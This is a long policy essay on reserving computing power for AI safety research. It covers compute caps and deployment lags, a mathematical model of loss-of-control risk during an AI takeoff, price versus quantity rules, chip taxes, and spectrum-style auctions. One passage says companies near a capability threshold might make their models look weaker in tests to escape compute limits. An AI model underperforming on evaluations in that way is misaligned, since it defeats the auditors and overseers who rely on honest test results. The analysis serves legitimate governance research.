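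The cap covers experiments as well as the training of new models. Eli Lifland, a colleague of theirs, explains why in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026). If a rule only delayed training runs, researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay, and the first run afterward could produce a sudden jump in ability.

Another way to slow capability research is a deployment lag, under which a company could use only models that were at least, say, nine months old for its AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) argues that caps are about as good as lags or slightly better, and that the best policy would combine the two. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag slows it more in the long run. A lag alone doesn't reserve any compute for safety either.

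### Shares that depend on a trigger

OpenAI's pledge and the November cap apply whatever happens. Lifland calls such limits unconditional, and contrasts them with limits that begin only when, for example, a model passes a capability threshold or an assessor finds too much risk. A conditional rule doesn't restrict companies until the danger appears, which may make it easier for them to accept. But it can also restrict one company while its rival carries on.

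*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that companies commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time AI scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more as it rises further. The index combines results from many tests into one number. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169.

ptd takes the 25 percent from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of the cost of building a plant. The 205 seems to come from comparing the damage that accidents and attacks have done. Chernobyl cost about $700 billion. The most damaging AI attack so far, by ptd's account, was the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion, when GPT-6 Astra was the strongest public model. ptd then assumes that the danger doubles with every 5 points. From 169 to 205 is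 36 points, or 7.2 doublings, which multiplies the danger by about 147. The same kind of attack would then cost between $440 billion and $880 billion, a range that includes the Chernobyl figure.

This is a weak basis for a precise threshold, and ptd calls the doubling rule heavily simplified and inaccurate. The nuclear comparison is also flawed, because much of what a plant's builders spend on safety goes on physical protection for that plant, such as backup cooling. The closest equivalent in AI is monitoring and other safeguards, not research. ptd's political argument is better. Companies might agree to a modest, specific commitment now, and once they had accepted the principle it would be easier to ask for more. ptd considers 25 percent too little for a point so close to AI that outperforms top experts, which one forecasting model places at 210.

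The Institute for Progress proposes that the government identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move compute and staff to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely, by serving customers and building new applications. Safety work here includes helping society withstand attacks as well as improving the models.

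Either use would satisfy the plan, so a company could comply entirely by selling more. That makes the plan closer to a cap than to a minimum for safety. The Institute for Progress lists among its open questions how best to use the freed resources and whether the government should influence that use. However, the plan costs companies very little if the feared risks never appear, and preserves most of AI's economic benefit if they do.

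If a new model crosses the threshold unexpectedly, a trigger can also leave companies too little time to contract for extra chips. A published schedule tied to an index gives more warning. It also gives a company near the threshold a reason to make its models look weaker in tests. AI Futures Project expects companies to try this if capability scores affect their compute limits, but thinks auditors with enough access could probably catch them.

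### What companies and governments have agreed to

No government has yet adopted any of these shares. The nearest thing to an industry-wide agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on September 29, 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies agreed to strengthen internal controls, hire an outside auditor to test them, and set up a board committee to review the findings. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) mentions no commitment on compute. The steps are voluntary, though Trump called the accord "morally binding" and its text leaves open the possibility of making them law.

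In December the White House published safety deadlines for AI companies, but none of them sets a share of compute for safety. By the end of 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to hold the first board review by then, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The monitoring teams will need some chips, but the companies will decide how many.

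No bill appears to set a share either. In November, Amodei, whose company published the only measured share, outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. A compute share isn't among them, though it could become one way to carry out pacing.

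In October 2026 Nvidia pledged $250 million of computing over five years to AI safety researchers in Britain, to be supplied by British cloud companies, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). This averages $50 million a year, about a ninth of what Anthropic's safety work may have used in a single quarter. Because the pledge is a fixed sum rather than a share of compute, it avoids the argument over what to count as the total. But like OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its 2023 chips, it will shrink relative to the industry's spending unless Nvidia adds to it.

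## What would a reservation cost, and who should give up the compute?

Anthropic's safety work probably uses about 4.4 percent of its compute. At the company's spending in the third quarter of 2026, raising that share to 25 percent would have shifted about $2 billion of computing a quarter to safety, twice its operating profit in the previous quarter. The company could take the chips from customers, who would get less service, or from capability research, which would delay stronger models. Gan built a mathematical model to compare the two options.

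### The model step by step

The model follows one lab through what Gan calls the takeoff period. It begins when AI can do all of a company's software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every kind of mental work. Without new rules it lasts 18 months. The lab's total compute, K, doubles every six months, and the lab divides it into three shares:

x + s + i = 1

The starting shares are 50 percent for capability research (x), 5 percent for safety research (s) and 45 percent for customers (i, for inference).

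Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. It grows at this pace:

pace of F = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

φ(F) is the productivity of research when the lab's best model has capability F. It rises tenfold over the period, because better models do research faster. The exponent ε measures how strongly the pace of research responds to compute. Gan sets it at 0.5, so a lab that halves its research share works at 71 percent of its old speed and finishes 4.1 months late. The delay would be 7.5 months with a fixed stock of chips, but the stock grows while the lab works.

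Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S:

growth of S = σ × (½ + ½ × √(s / 5%))

The constant σ, 0.086 a month, is the rate at which knowledge grows at the starting share. The first ½ represents learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a lab picks up from watching its models in use. The second term grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent raises the bracket from 1 to about 1.21, which means only about a fifth more learning.

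The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The hazard, λ, is the chance per month that this happens if it hasn't happened already:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × pace of F] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the danger of running a model of capability F for a month, and k(F) is the danger of training the next, stronger one. Slowing down means more months at each level, which adds to the first kind of danger and leaves the total of the second unchanged. The last factor shrinks both as knowledge grows. Every time S rises by 0.69, the hazard at a given level and pace halves, which takes about eight months at the starting share. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives H, and the probability of catastrophe is

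P = 1 − e^(−H)

At full speed H is 1.39, so P is 75 percent.

A regulator tries to make H as small as possible within two limits. A service budget caps customers' losses at 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during the takeoff period. A deadline requires that no level of capability arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake the lab.

Gan values service by the square root of the compute behind it, adjusted for the quality of the model. This means that customers lose the least valuable uses first. If their share falls from 45 to 35.23 percent, they lose 22 percent of their chips but a smaller part of the value:

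1 − √(35.23 / 45) = 0.115

That uses up the budget. The 9.77 percentage points they give up raise safety's share from 5 to 14.77 percent. Knowledge then grows 36 percent faster, the hazard halves about every six months instead of every eight, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent.

The same formulas can estimate the effects of the 25 percent safety floor that AI Futures Project proposed. If all the extra compute came from customers, they would lose about 25 percent of the value of their service, more than twice Gan's budget. If it came from capability research, the lab's completion would be delayed by three months. The group's full plan, which leaves capability research only 5 percent, would delay completion by 15 months and miss the deadline. With the spillover the group assumes, the delay would be about 10 months.

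### Customers or capability research?

Moving a percentage point of compute into safety has the same direct benefit wherever it comes from. Taking it from capability research also delays each level of capability, which gives safety knowledge more time to grow beforehand. At the 14.77 percent share, Gan finds that a point taken from research cuts the hazard by 25 percent more than a point taken from customers. It also delays completion by 0.11 months, a little over three days.

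How much that delay hurts customers depends on whether they can use the half of the lab's chips that come free when the frontier is finished and capability research stops. If customers can use all of them, their share rises from 45 to 95 percent, so each month of delay postpones a large gain. If the chips suit only training, or customers don't want that much more computing power, their share stays at 45 percent and they lose only some quality by waiting.

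Gan compares how much hazard safety compute removes per unit of service lost when it comes from customers and when it comes from capability research. Taking it from customers removes 0.084. Taking it from capability research removes 0.062 if customers could use all the freed chips, and 0.111 if they could use none. The two sources are equal if customers could use 63.5 percent of the freed chips after completion. If they could use more, the extra safety compute should come from customers now. Otherwise, some should come from capability research as well.

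The 63.5 percent break-even point applies to a lab that starts with half its compute in capability research. In a lab with a larger research share, losing one percentage point slows research less. The slowdown is 1 percent when the share falls from 50 to 49 percent, but only 0.7 percent when it falls from 73 to 72. Customers of such a lab also have fewer chips, so each one they lose is worth more to them. Once research's share passes 64 percent, the break-even point rises above 95 percent, which is more than customers could ever receive, so research should give up the compute whatever happens afterwards.

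Anthropic seems to be past that mark. Based on its accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. The 2025 figure is at least 62 percent, just short of the mark. But both figures include free users, internal tools and safety work, so the share for capability research alone could still be below 64 percent. The result may also differ for other companies. Gan cites estimates that research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 but only about half in 2025.

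Evidence on prices supports the same conclusion as the 2026 accounts. Gan cites a study of the market for language models in which a 1 percent price cut raised use by just over 1 percent. In the model, that means extra compute adds very little to customers' total value. Research should still give up the compute rather than customers, because the square-root rule already counts customers' losses as mild at first. With a curve flatter than the square root, the value of the service depends on having some compute at all, and the loss from each further cut grows quickly relative to what finishing early would add. The study measured short-run responses, though, and businesses may find many more uses for cheap AI over several years.

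The size of the reservation matters too, because each further percentage point taken from customers hurts them more than the last. If all the added safety compute came from customers, then once safety had 28 percent of compute and customers had 22, taking the next point from capability research would do less harm, even if customers could use every freed chip. A 25 percent floor for safety comes close to that level.

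Anthropic says demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply. Gan infers that the company already turns away paying work to keep chips for research, so it must value the research more than the revenue it gives up. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of competitors, which is worth a great deal to Anthropic but much less to the public. This is a good reason to take the extra safety compute from capability research first.

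### Spending early

The 57.7 percent above comes from holding safety's share constant. Gan gets a better result for the same loss of service by giving safety more compute at the beginning and less later. In the simplest version, safety's share is 25.8 percent until capability reaches 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1, then returns to 5 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 52.1 percent. With twelve stages, the share starts at more than a third and comes down in steps, and the probability falls to 51 percent.

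If the probability at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent. In both cases, H falls by the same proportion, a little under half. Letting the regulator slow capability research as well improves the twelve-stage result by less than one point, so at this budget the timing matters more than the source.

Devoting compute to safety early works in the model because knowledge gained at the start protects the lab in every later month. Customers also lose less, since early AI models are weaker and there are fewer chips. But the early phase is long, because progress is slow at first. Capability doesn't reach 0.3 until about month 12 of 18, and the simple rule keeps safety at a quarter of compute until then.

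AI Futures Project would rather save its extra time for later, when AI systems can do more of the safety research. Gan's result assumes that the lab learns as much from a given share of compute in month 2 as in month 16, and that lessons from weaker models still hold for stronger ones. The case for using compute early is weaker if the worst faults appear only in the stronger models. Later use would be better if safety research became more than three times as productive over the period, and AI systems doing the research might well achieve that.

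### What the numbers rest on

Nobody has measured the inputs that matter most. The one year that a rival needs to catch up is AI Futures Project's estimate for China. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from the group's illustrative example, as does the judgment that careful regulation could reduce 75 percent to 40. Gan treats the drop to 40 percent as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and chooses σ to fit, so the productivity of safety research in the model is a guess based on another guess. The twelve-stage plan ends at 51 percent under that assumption, but it would end at 58 if the pause reduced the risk only to 50 percent, and at 43 if the pause reduced it to 30.

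The advice on who should pay is less sensitive to the risk figures but very sensitive to some economic ones. Gan varied the inputs one at a time:

| Change to the model | Break-even customer share | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Depends on what customers could use |
| Full-speed risk anywhere from 5 to 90 percent | 63.5% | Depends |
| Takeoff period of 9 or 36 months | About 61% | Depends |
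| Capability research starts with 65 percent of compute | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Research pace responds weakly to compute (ε = 0.3) | 98.2% | Capability research |
| Research pace responds fully to compute (ε = 1) | 41.1% | Customers |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no compute | 116% | Capability research |
| Service valued by the fourth root of compute | 239.9% | Capability research |
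| Service valued by compute to the power 0.75 | 42.9% | Customers |

A break-even share above 100 percent means that research is the cheaper source however much customers could use.

Every row assumes one regulated lab, whose rival appears only as a deadline and never reacts. The lab buys the same number of chips whatever the rule, although in practice a company that had to give up a quarter of them might buy more or fewer. The model also assumes that nobody disguises capability research as safety research, and that the danger ends when the frontier is finished. If the danger instead continues at full strength, the probability of catastrophe is still 99 percent under a constant customer-funded rule, so a reservation alone would hardly help.

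Gan's main results also assume that safety research doesn't advance capability. Under that assumption, a regulator who set a fixed share before knowing how productive safety research was came within 0.3 percentage points of one who knew. When safety research did advance capability, the gap reached 5.9 points at the standard budget. So a legislature could sensibly set a share before knowing how well safety research works, but it would want to know how much of that research also makes models stronger.

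### A fixed share or a fixed price

A safety floor is a quantity rule, under which the government sets the amount of safety compute and the company bears whatever it costs. Under a price rule, the government would pay companies a set rate per GPU-hour of safety research, or charge them for other uses, and let them choose the amount. Pizer (1997) explains in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* that taxes fix the cost of the last unit but leave the amount uncertain, while quotas do the reverse.

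The choice between setting a price and setting a quantity matters only when the government has incomplete information. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) shows that for every quantity there is a price that produces it, and that finding either one takes the same information.

Suppose the government wants 100 million GPU-hours for safety and offers the company $2 an hour, because it expects the last of those hours to be worth $2 to the company in other uses. Suppose too that the cost of giving up one more hour rises by one cent for each million hours the company gives up. If demand then jumps and every hour is worth 50 cents more than expected, the company supplies only 50 million hours. If every hour is worth 50 cents less, it supplies 150 million. Under a rule that fixes the quantity, it supplies 100 million in both cases, even when that is clearly too many or too few.

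Weitzman worked out which mistake costs more:

advantage of the price rule = V × (c − b) / (2c²)

V is the variance of the surprise in cost, here 0.5² = 0.25. The slope c is how fast the cost of another hour rises, here 0.01 (1 cent per extra million hours), and b is how fast its benefit falls. If the benefit falls by only 0.2 cents per extra million hours, the price rule is better by $10 million on average. If it falls by 4 cents, the quantity rule is better by $37.5 million. *Price vs Quantity* (Bourany, 2023) points out that uncertainty about the benefit doesn't appear in the formula. This is convenient, because the benefit of safety research is the hardest thing here to estimate.

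Weitzman's example of a steep benefit is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of planes. Ordering airlines to supply them would be inefficient, because some could do it much more cheaply than others. But offering a price would be worse, since too few planes would mean disaster and extra ones would be useless.

Safety compute has no such cliff in Gan's model, but a fixed share is still better because of the slopes. When safety has 15 percent of compute and customers have 35 percent, moving five percentage points from customers to safety makes another hour of safety research 13 percent less productive, but another hour of customer service only 8 percent more valuable. So b is larger than c, provided 15 percent was about the right share to begin with.

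Weitzman also assumed that surprises about cost and benefit are unrelated, which may be wrong for AI. A sudden advance could make chips more valuable to a company and its models more dangerous at the same time. Under a price rule, the company would then cut its safety compute just when the public needed more of it. A quantity rule may also be easier to enforce. Weitzman noted that checking whether somebody has reached a set level can be much cheaper than measuring along a continuous scale. An auditor of a safety floor only has to confirm that the company met it, while a subsidy would need an accurate count of every hour of safety compute.

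A quantity rule can still use a market, as in a cap-and-trade system, where the government limits the total and companies buy and sell permits. AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement would cap the production of AI chips, sell the permits to the highest bidders and give the proceeds to citizens. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) calls this equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a basic income, though harder to evade because companies pay before they build. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) shows mathematically that profit-seeking companies would use less compute under cap-and-trade.

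Both schemes shrink the total without moving any compute to safety, but the same idea could apply to a safety floor. A company with a strong safety team could do more than its share and sell the surplus to a company without one. Society would get more safety research for the same compute, but the buyer could end up with the least-studied models in the industry.

### A tax on AI chips

A tax on chips would raise money for safety research without anyone reserving compute. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones ends a paper on AI risk by asking whether governments should impose such a tax. The published version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), starts from the value that Americans seem to place on their own lives. That value implies that a person would pay about $100,000, more than a year's average income, to avoid a 1 percent chance of death. If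 AI posed such a risk over the next two decades, spending 5 percent of national income a year to reduce it could be worthwhile, depending on how well the spending worked. In most of the cases Jones tried, spending at least 1 percent was justified, even with no weight on future generations.

One percent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion a year. Safety researchers couldn't use nearly that much soon, so the practical question is how to raise a much smaller sum. A 1 percent levy on the nearly $700 billion that the big cloud companies planned to invest in 2026 would raise about $7 billion, four times what Anthropic's safety work would cost in a year at its probable third-quarter rate.

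*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) argues that AI taxes are practical because tax agencies already know how to assess, collect and audit taxes, and because the US Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority, while most other laws need more votes in the Senate. But the money goes into the general budget unless the law reserves it for a purpose. One precedent for reserving it is the US fees on tobacco companies, which help fund tobacco regulation.

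*A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* makes a standard economic objection, citing Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees's result that governments should generally avoid taxing goods that businesses use to make other goods. Such taxes make production less efficient, and the government could raise the same money by taxing what consumers buy. Faivre and Cen would answer that frontier developers impose a risk of catastrophe on everyone else without paying for it, and taxing a harmful activity is the usual exception. But most of a general chip tax would fall on other users, since the five leading laboratories used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

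The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* describes another difficulty. A tax high enough to slow AI shrinks the activity being taxed, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI. Someone who only wants to fund safety research can keep the rate low and accept that the tax probably won't slow AI much.

A tax on every chip also leaves a company's priorities unchanged. It makes safety and capability experiments more expensive by the same proportion, and exempting safety experiments would require telling the two apart, as a safety floor does. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competing developers who divide the compute they buy between performance and safety. When the developers are alike, more expensive compute makes them safer only if performance grows faster with compute than safety does.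 Gan assumes that doubling compute speeds up capability research by 41 percent and safety learning by 21 percent, which meets that condition. If safety instead grew faster with compute than performance does, a tax would make developers less safe.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* finds that subsidising a developer that cares much more about safety than its competitors usually reduces the danger, but subsidising one that cares only a little more often increases it. So a government shouldn't assume it can reduce the danger by giving cheap compute to whichever company seems slightly more careful.

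### Cash or computing time

A scheme could give researchers cash or computing time. Cash is more flexible, because a group can spend it on chips or salaries, depending on what it needs. Much of safety research seems short of skilled people and of judges who can pick good projects, so a scheme that offered only computing time would leave some groups with hours they couldn't use.

Computing time is worth more than its price when researchers can't easily buy it. Even Anthropic had to pay extra for short-term compute in 2026, and a small research group would be in a worse position. Rising prices also reduce what a cash grant can buy. A $1 million grant buys 500,000 GPU-hours at $2 each, but only about 385,000 after a 30 percent price rise like the one in early 2026. A grant of hours protects the researcher from such rises. If prices fell, as they may when new data centres open, cash would be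 the better deal.

Cash grants and reservations also take chips from different users. Because the supply of chips is nearly fixed for a year or so, researchers with cash would mostly outbid other renters, such as start-ups and university departments, and the frontier companies' own clusters would be unaffected. A reservation takes chips directly from those clusters. It can also include access to an unreleased model, which a company can refuse to sell at any price.

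Some Chinese cities use a mixture of the two. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), Shenzhen has a fund of 500 million yuan a year (about $70 million) that pays up to half of a company's compute costs. The company chooses its supplier, and having to pay the other half discourages waste. Many safety groups have no revenue, though, and couldn't pay their half. In the paper's model, such subsidies benefit consumers because cheaper compute leads to cheaper and better AI services, but that alone doesn't show that the benefit is worth the public money.

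Cash is probably better for most outside researchers, who study small open models. Reserved compute makes more sense for work on frontier models, where researchers with cash can't buy chips quickly enough and can't buy access to the models at all.

### Would rivals abroad gain?

The most common objection to all this is that foreign competitors, above all in China, wouldn't have to do the same. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) that a compute tax would slow productivity growth and drive investment abroad. *AI Cap-and-Trade* acknowledges a security version of the argument: if very large amounts of compute are the way to AI that matches people across the board, a rival may get there before a country that holds back.

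The objection is weakest when the compute is taken from customers, because in Gan's model that delays no capability. It still has a downside for the country, because people who can't get enough access to an American model may start using a Chinese one. The company would also lose revenue that it could have spent on chips, and Gan's model doesn't include revenue.

If the reserved compute comes from capability research, the country gives up some of its lead, so the size of that lead matters. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much by copying American models and methods. In Gan's model, a 25 percent floor would cause a three-month delay, which is shorter than either figure, but the 15-month delay from the group's full plan would exceed both.

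Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the US lead over China should be measured in chips rather than months, because the advantage in chips is more durable. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. That is close to the square root of 3.5, which matches Gan's assumption that research scales with the square root of compute.

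Suppose also that both laboratories start with half their compute in capability research and that only the American one faces a rule. If a 25 percent safety floor comes entirely out of capability research, that share falls from 50 to 30 percent, and the American lab still works about 1.45 times as fast as its rival. Under a 15 percent cap on capability research, the two work at about the same speed. If the American lab can use only 5 percent for capability research, it works at about 60 percent of its rival's speed, or 85 percent with the spillover that AI Futures Project assumes. So it looks as if the American lab could reserve a large share of its compute for safety and stay ahead, but the strictest plan would use up its lead and couldn't last long unless China slowed down too.

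The objection is also weaker if Chinese agents can steal finished models, because an American lab's faster progress would then partly benefit China. Parrack and AI Futures Project both argue that a slower pace would give companies time to protect their models. Parrack adds that racing hasn't always produced fast progress, since OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

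Parrack's answer depends on the United States keeping its advantage in chips. That advantage would shrink if export controls failed, and it would matter less if China pooled its compute in one project while American companies kept theirs separate. A government could guard against both by making the reservation shrink automatically when the measured gap narrows, but the companies bound by it would then have a reason to exaggerate how fast China was catching up.

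## How do spectrum auctions work, and what carries over to compute?

If a government steers compute towards safety research, someone has to choose who gets it. One option is an auction with a discount or a reserved portion for safety groups. Most experience with such auctions comes from radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that broadcasters and phone companies use to send signals. Governments license spectrum because two users of the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other. The United States gave these licences away for 67 years before it began selling them.

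### From hearings to auctions

From 1927, US regulators held hearings to compare rival applicants and gave each licence for free to the one they thought would best serve the "public interest". Winners could also sell their licences. Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, describes the hearings as wasteful and highly political.

In the 1980s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had more than 1,400 mobile-phone licences to award, and Congress let it use lotteries. It received nearly 400,000 applications. Applicants had to show that they could build a phone network, so firms known as application mills prepared the engineering plans and financial documents for them. Hazlett estimates that competing for these licences wasted between $500 million and $1 billion. A lottery for free frontier compute could cause similar waste, since winning might be worth millions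 of dollars.

Leo Herzel, a law student, proposed auctioning licences in 1951, and the economist Ronald Coase made the fuller case in 1959. In a passage reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023), Coase asked why a commission, rather than the "ordinary pricing mechanism", should decide whether the police, a taxi service or an oil company used a frequency. He argued that scarcity, the usual justification, did not make a commission necessary, because land and labour are also scarce and people buy and sell them without one. He also wanted licence holders to be free to trade afterwards, so that a station suffering interference could pay its neighbour to change its hours or power.

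*Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011) recounts that regulators and industry were hostile to the idea of auctioning spectrum. Congress did not authorise auctions until 1993, and it exempted broadcasters and anyone renewing a licence. The first auction opened on July 25, 1994, and raised $617 million for ten paging licences after 47 rounds of bidding over five days. By the end of 2008, the FCC had held 73 auctions and collected $52.6 billion. Winning bids reflect what buyers expect to earn, and those expectations can be wrong, as they were when the paging business turned out to be unprofitable.

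### Two blocks of compute

Suppose a seller has two equal blocks of compute. A company values its first block at $6 million and a second at $4 million. Two safety groups each want one block, which group A values at $3 million and group B at $2 million.

Under Vickrey pricing, named after the economist William Vickrey, everyone submits a sealed bid and the seller picks the combination of bids with the highest total. Here the company wins both blocks, for a total of $10 million. Each winner then pays for what its presence costs the other bidders:

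payment = (others' best total without the winner) − (others' total with the winner)

Without the company, A and B would have won one block each, worth a combined $5 million to them. Because the company wins, they get nothing, so it pays $5 million. Its bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays, so it has no reason to bid less than the blocks are worth to it.

The result is efficient if the auction affects only the bidders. But suppose each block that goes to safety research also brings $3 million of benefit to outsiders. Giving one block each to the company and A is then worth 6 + 3 + 3 = $12 million, compared with $10 million if the company takes both. The outsiders could in principle pool their money to help A pay, but there could be millions of them, each with little to gain from organising a collection. Coase's case for prices is much weaker where bids leave out most of the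 benefit.

A bidding credit of $3 million per block corrects for this. The seller adds $3 million to each safety group's bid when comparing bids and takes $3 million off the price if the group wins. A's bid now counts as $6 million and B's as $5 million, so the company and A win one block each. The company pays $5 million, because it keeps B out. A also keeps B out and owes $5 million, or $2 million after the credit. A set-aside instead closes one or both blocks to the company. The results are as follows:

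| Rule | Who gets the blocks | Worth to everyone | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help for safety | Company takes both | $10m | $5m |
| $3m bidding credit | Company and A | $12m | $7m |
| One-block set-aside | Company and A | $12m | $4m |
| Two-block set-aside | A and B | $11m | $0 |

The credit raises more money than an auction with no help for safety, even though the seller is giving a discount. B wins nothing, but its stronger bid makes the company pay as much for one block as it would pay for two without the credit. The one-block set-aside reaches the same split but raises $3 million less, because B's bid gets no boost. The background paper for the 2020 Nobel prize in economics (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) cites estimates that each dollar raised in tax costs society another 17 to 56 cents in lost activity. If the seller is a government, raising the $3 million at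 auction instead of through tax would therefore avoid between $0.5 million and $1.7 million in lost activity.

Setting aside two blocks is too much, because the company's first block is worth more than anything B could do with it. In this example, it is still better than doing nothing, but it wouldn't be if the outside benefit were below $2.5 million a block.

The regulator doesn't need to set the credit exactly, because any amount between $1 million and $4 million produces the best split. The credit also lets the split change if the company's needs change. If a surge in demand made each block worth $3 million more to the company, the company should have both, and with the credit it would outbid A. Under the set-aside, A would keep its block, at a loss to society of $1 million. But a safety group planning a year of experiments may care more about a guaranteed block than about that $1 million.

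### Bidding in rounds

The FCC had far more than two licences to sell, and bidders would have struggled to value every combination in advance. It adopted the simultaneous ascending auction, designed mainly by the economists Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee. All the licences are on sale at once. In each round, bidders can raise the price of any licence, and the auctioneer then names a provisional winner for each. No licence is sold until bidding has stopped on all of them, so a bidder who is outbid on one can switch to another.

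In the example, the prices of both blocks rise together. B drops out at $2 million and A at $3 million, so the company wins both blocks for about $6 million.

The company could instead stop bidding for a second block when B leaves at $2 million. The auction would then end with one block each for the company and A. The company would make a profit of 6 − 2 = $4 million, the same as if it kept bidding and paid $6 million for two blocks worth $10 million. If A valued its block at slightly more than $3 million, holding back would be more profitable. Economists call this demand reduction. With Vickrey pricing the company would make $5 million on two blocks and $4 million on one, so it wouldn't hold back. Demand reduction helps A here, but in general it gives items to bidders who value them less and lowers the seller's revenue. It is most profitable for large bidders, and the frontier companies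 would be very large ones.

Bidders may also prefer to wait and see what others do. The FCC prevents this with activity rules, which it explains in *Duration of Bidding*. Before the auction, each bidder makes a deposit that sets how much it may bid for in a round. It must then bid on a set portion of that amount in every round or lose some of its right to bid later. If the rule required full activity, a company that had paid a deposit for two blocks but bid on only one in an early round could bid on only one in later rounds.

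Rounds can also help bidders to collude. Klemperer (2002) describes how bidders can use low early bids to signal who should get what, and then all stop bidding. One example it gives is Germany's 1999 sale of ten blocks of spectrum. The FCC shows everyone the bids after each round but keeps the bidders' names secret until the auction ends. Hiding names would work less well in an auction of frontier compute, because a handful of companies would want most of the chips and could probably recognise one another from the size of their bids.

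### When one block is no use without the other

Suppose group A has a bigger project, worth $9 million if it gets both blocks and nothing if it gets only one. It can afford up to $4.5 million a block. The company stops bidding for a second block at $4 million, but keeps bidding for one block until the price reaches $6 million. If A stops at $4.5 million, it may have to pay that much for a single block it can't use. If it keeps bidding until the company gives up, it pays $12 million for a $9 million project. This is the exposure problem, and it might keep a cautious group out of the auction.

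Large AI experiments often face this problem, because a training run needs many linked chips at once. Phone companies have a similar problem with neighbouring regions. Package bidding solves it by letting a bidder make an all-or-nothing offer for a combination. If A offered $9 million for the pair, it would lose to the company's $10 million and owe nothing. With the $3 million credit on each block, A's offer would count as $15 million and win, and A would pay $5 million after the credit.

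The best-known format with package bids is the combinatorial clock auction. The auctioneer announces a price for each item, every bidder names the one package it wants at those prices, and prices rise for items where demand exceeds supply. When prices stop rising, bidders can submit sealed bids on any other packages. The auctioneer then finds the set of bids with the highest total value and charges the winners using a version of Vickrey pricing.

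Designers modify Vickrey's rule because it can fail badly when a bidder needs a whole package. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives an example that also works with the two blocks. Suppose the company needs both blocks or neither and bids $10 million for the pair. A and B agree to bid $10 million each for one block, and they win because their bids total $20 million. The other bidders would get $10 million of value with or without A, so A owes nothing, and the same is true of B. A single group registered under two names could do the same. In the original example, where the company also has a use for one block, the trick fails and A and B pay $6 million each.

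One remedy is to require the winners to pay, in total, at least as much as any group of losers offered. A and B would then owe $10 million for blocks worth $5 million to them. *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2001) shows that an ascending auction can reach such prices if everyone bids straightforwardly. But package auctions are complicated, and the Academy notes that small bidders tend to do disproportionately badly in combinatorial clock auctions. This may discourage them from entering, a serious drawback for a scheme meant to help small safety groups.

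### The companies already have the chips

The FCC could sell spectrum licences because the government controlled the spectrum. Frontier companies own or lease their chips, so a government that wanted to auction chips would first have to buy or rent them, or pass a law requiring companies to give some up.

The closest precedent is the FCC's incentive auction, which finished in 2017. Television stations held frequencies that mobile-phone companies wanted. The FCC first held a reverse auction, in which stations competed by offering to give up their rights for lower payments. It then sold the freed frequencies in an ordinary auction. The FCC paid the stations $10.1 billion and sold the frequencies for $19.8 billion.

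A compute version probably wouldn't pay for itself. In the example, the company already has both blocks and wants at least $4 million to part with the second. A can pay only $3 million, so the government has to add at least $1 million, which is worthwhile because the outside benefit is $3 million. But a lone company that knew these figures could hold out for nearly $6 million. Competition among several companies to supply the block would keep the price closer to $4 million.

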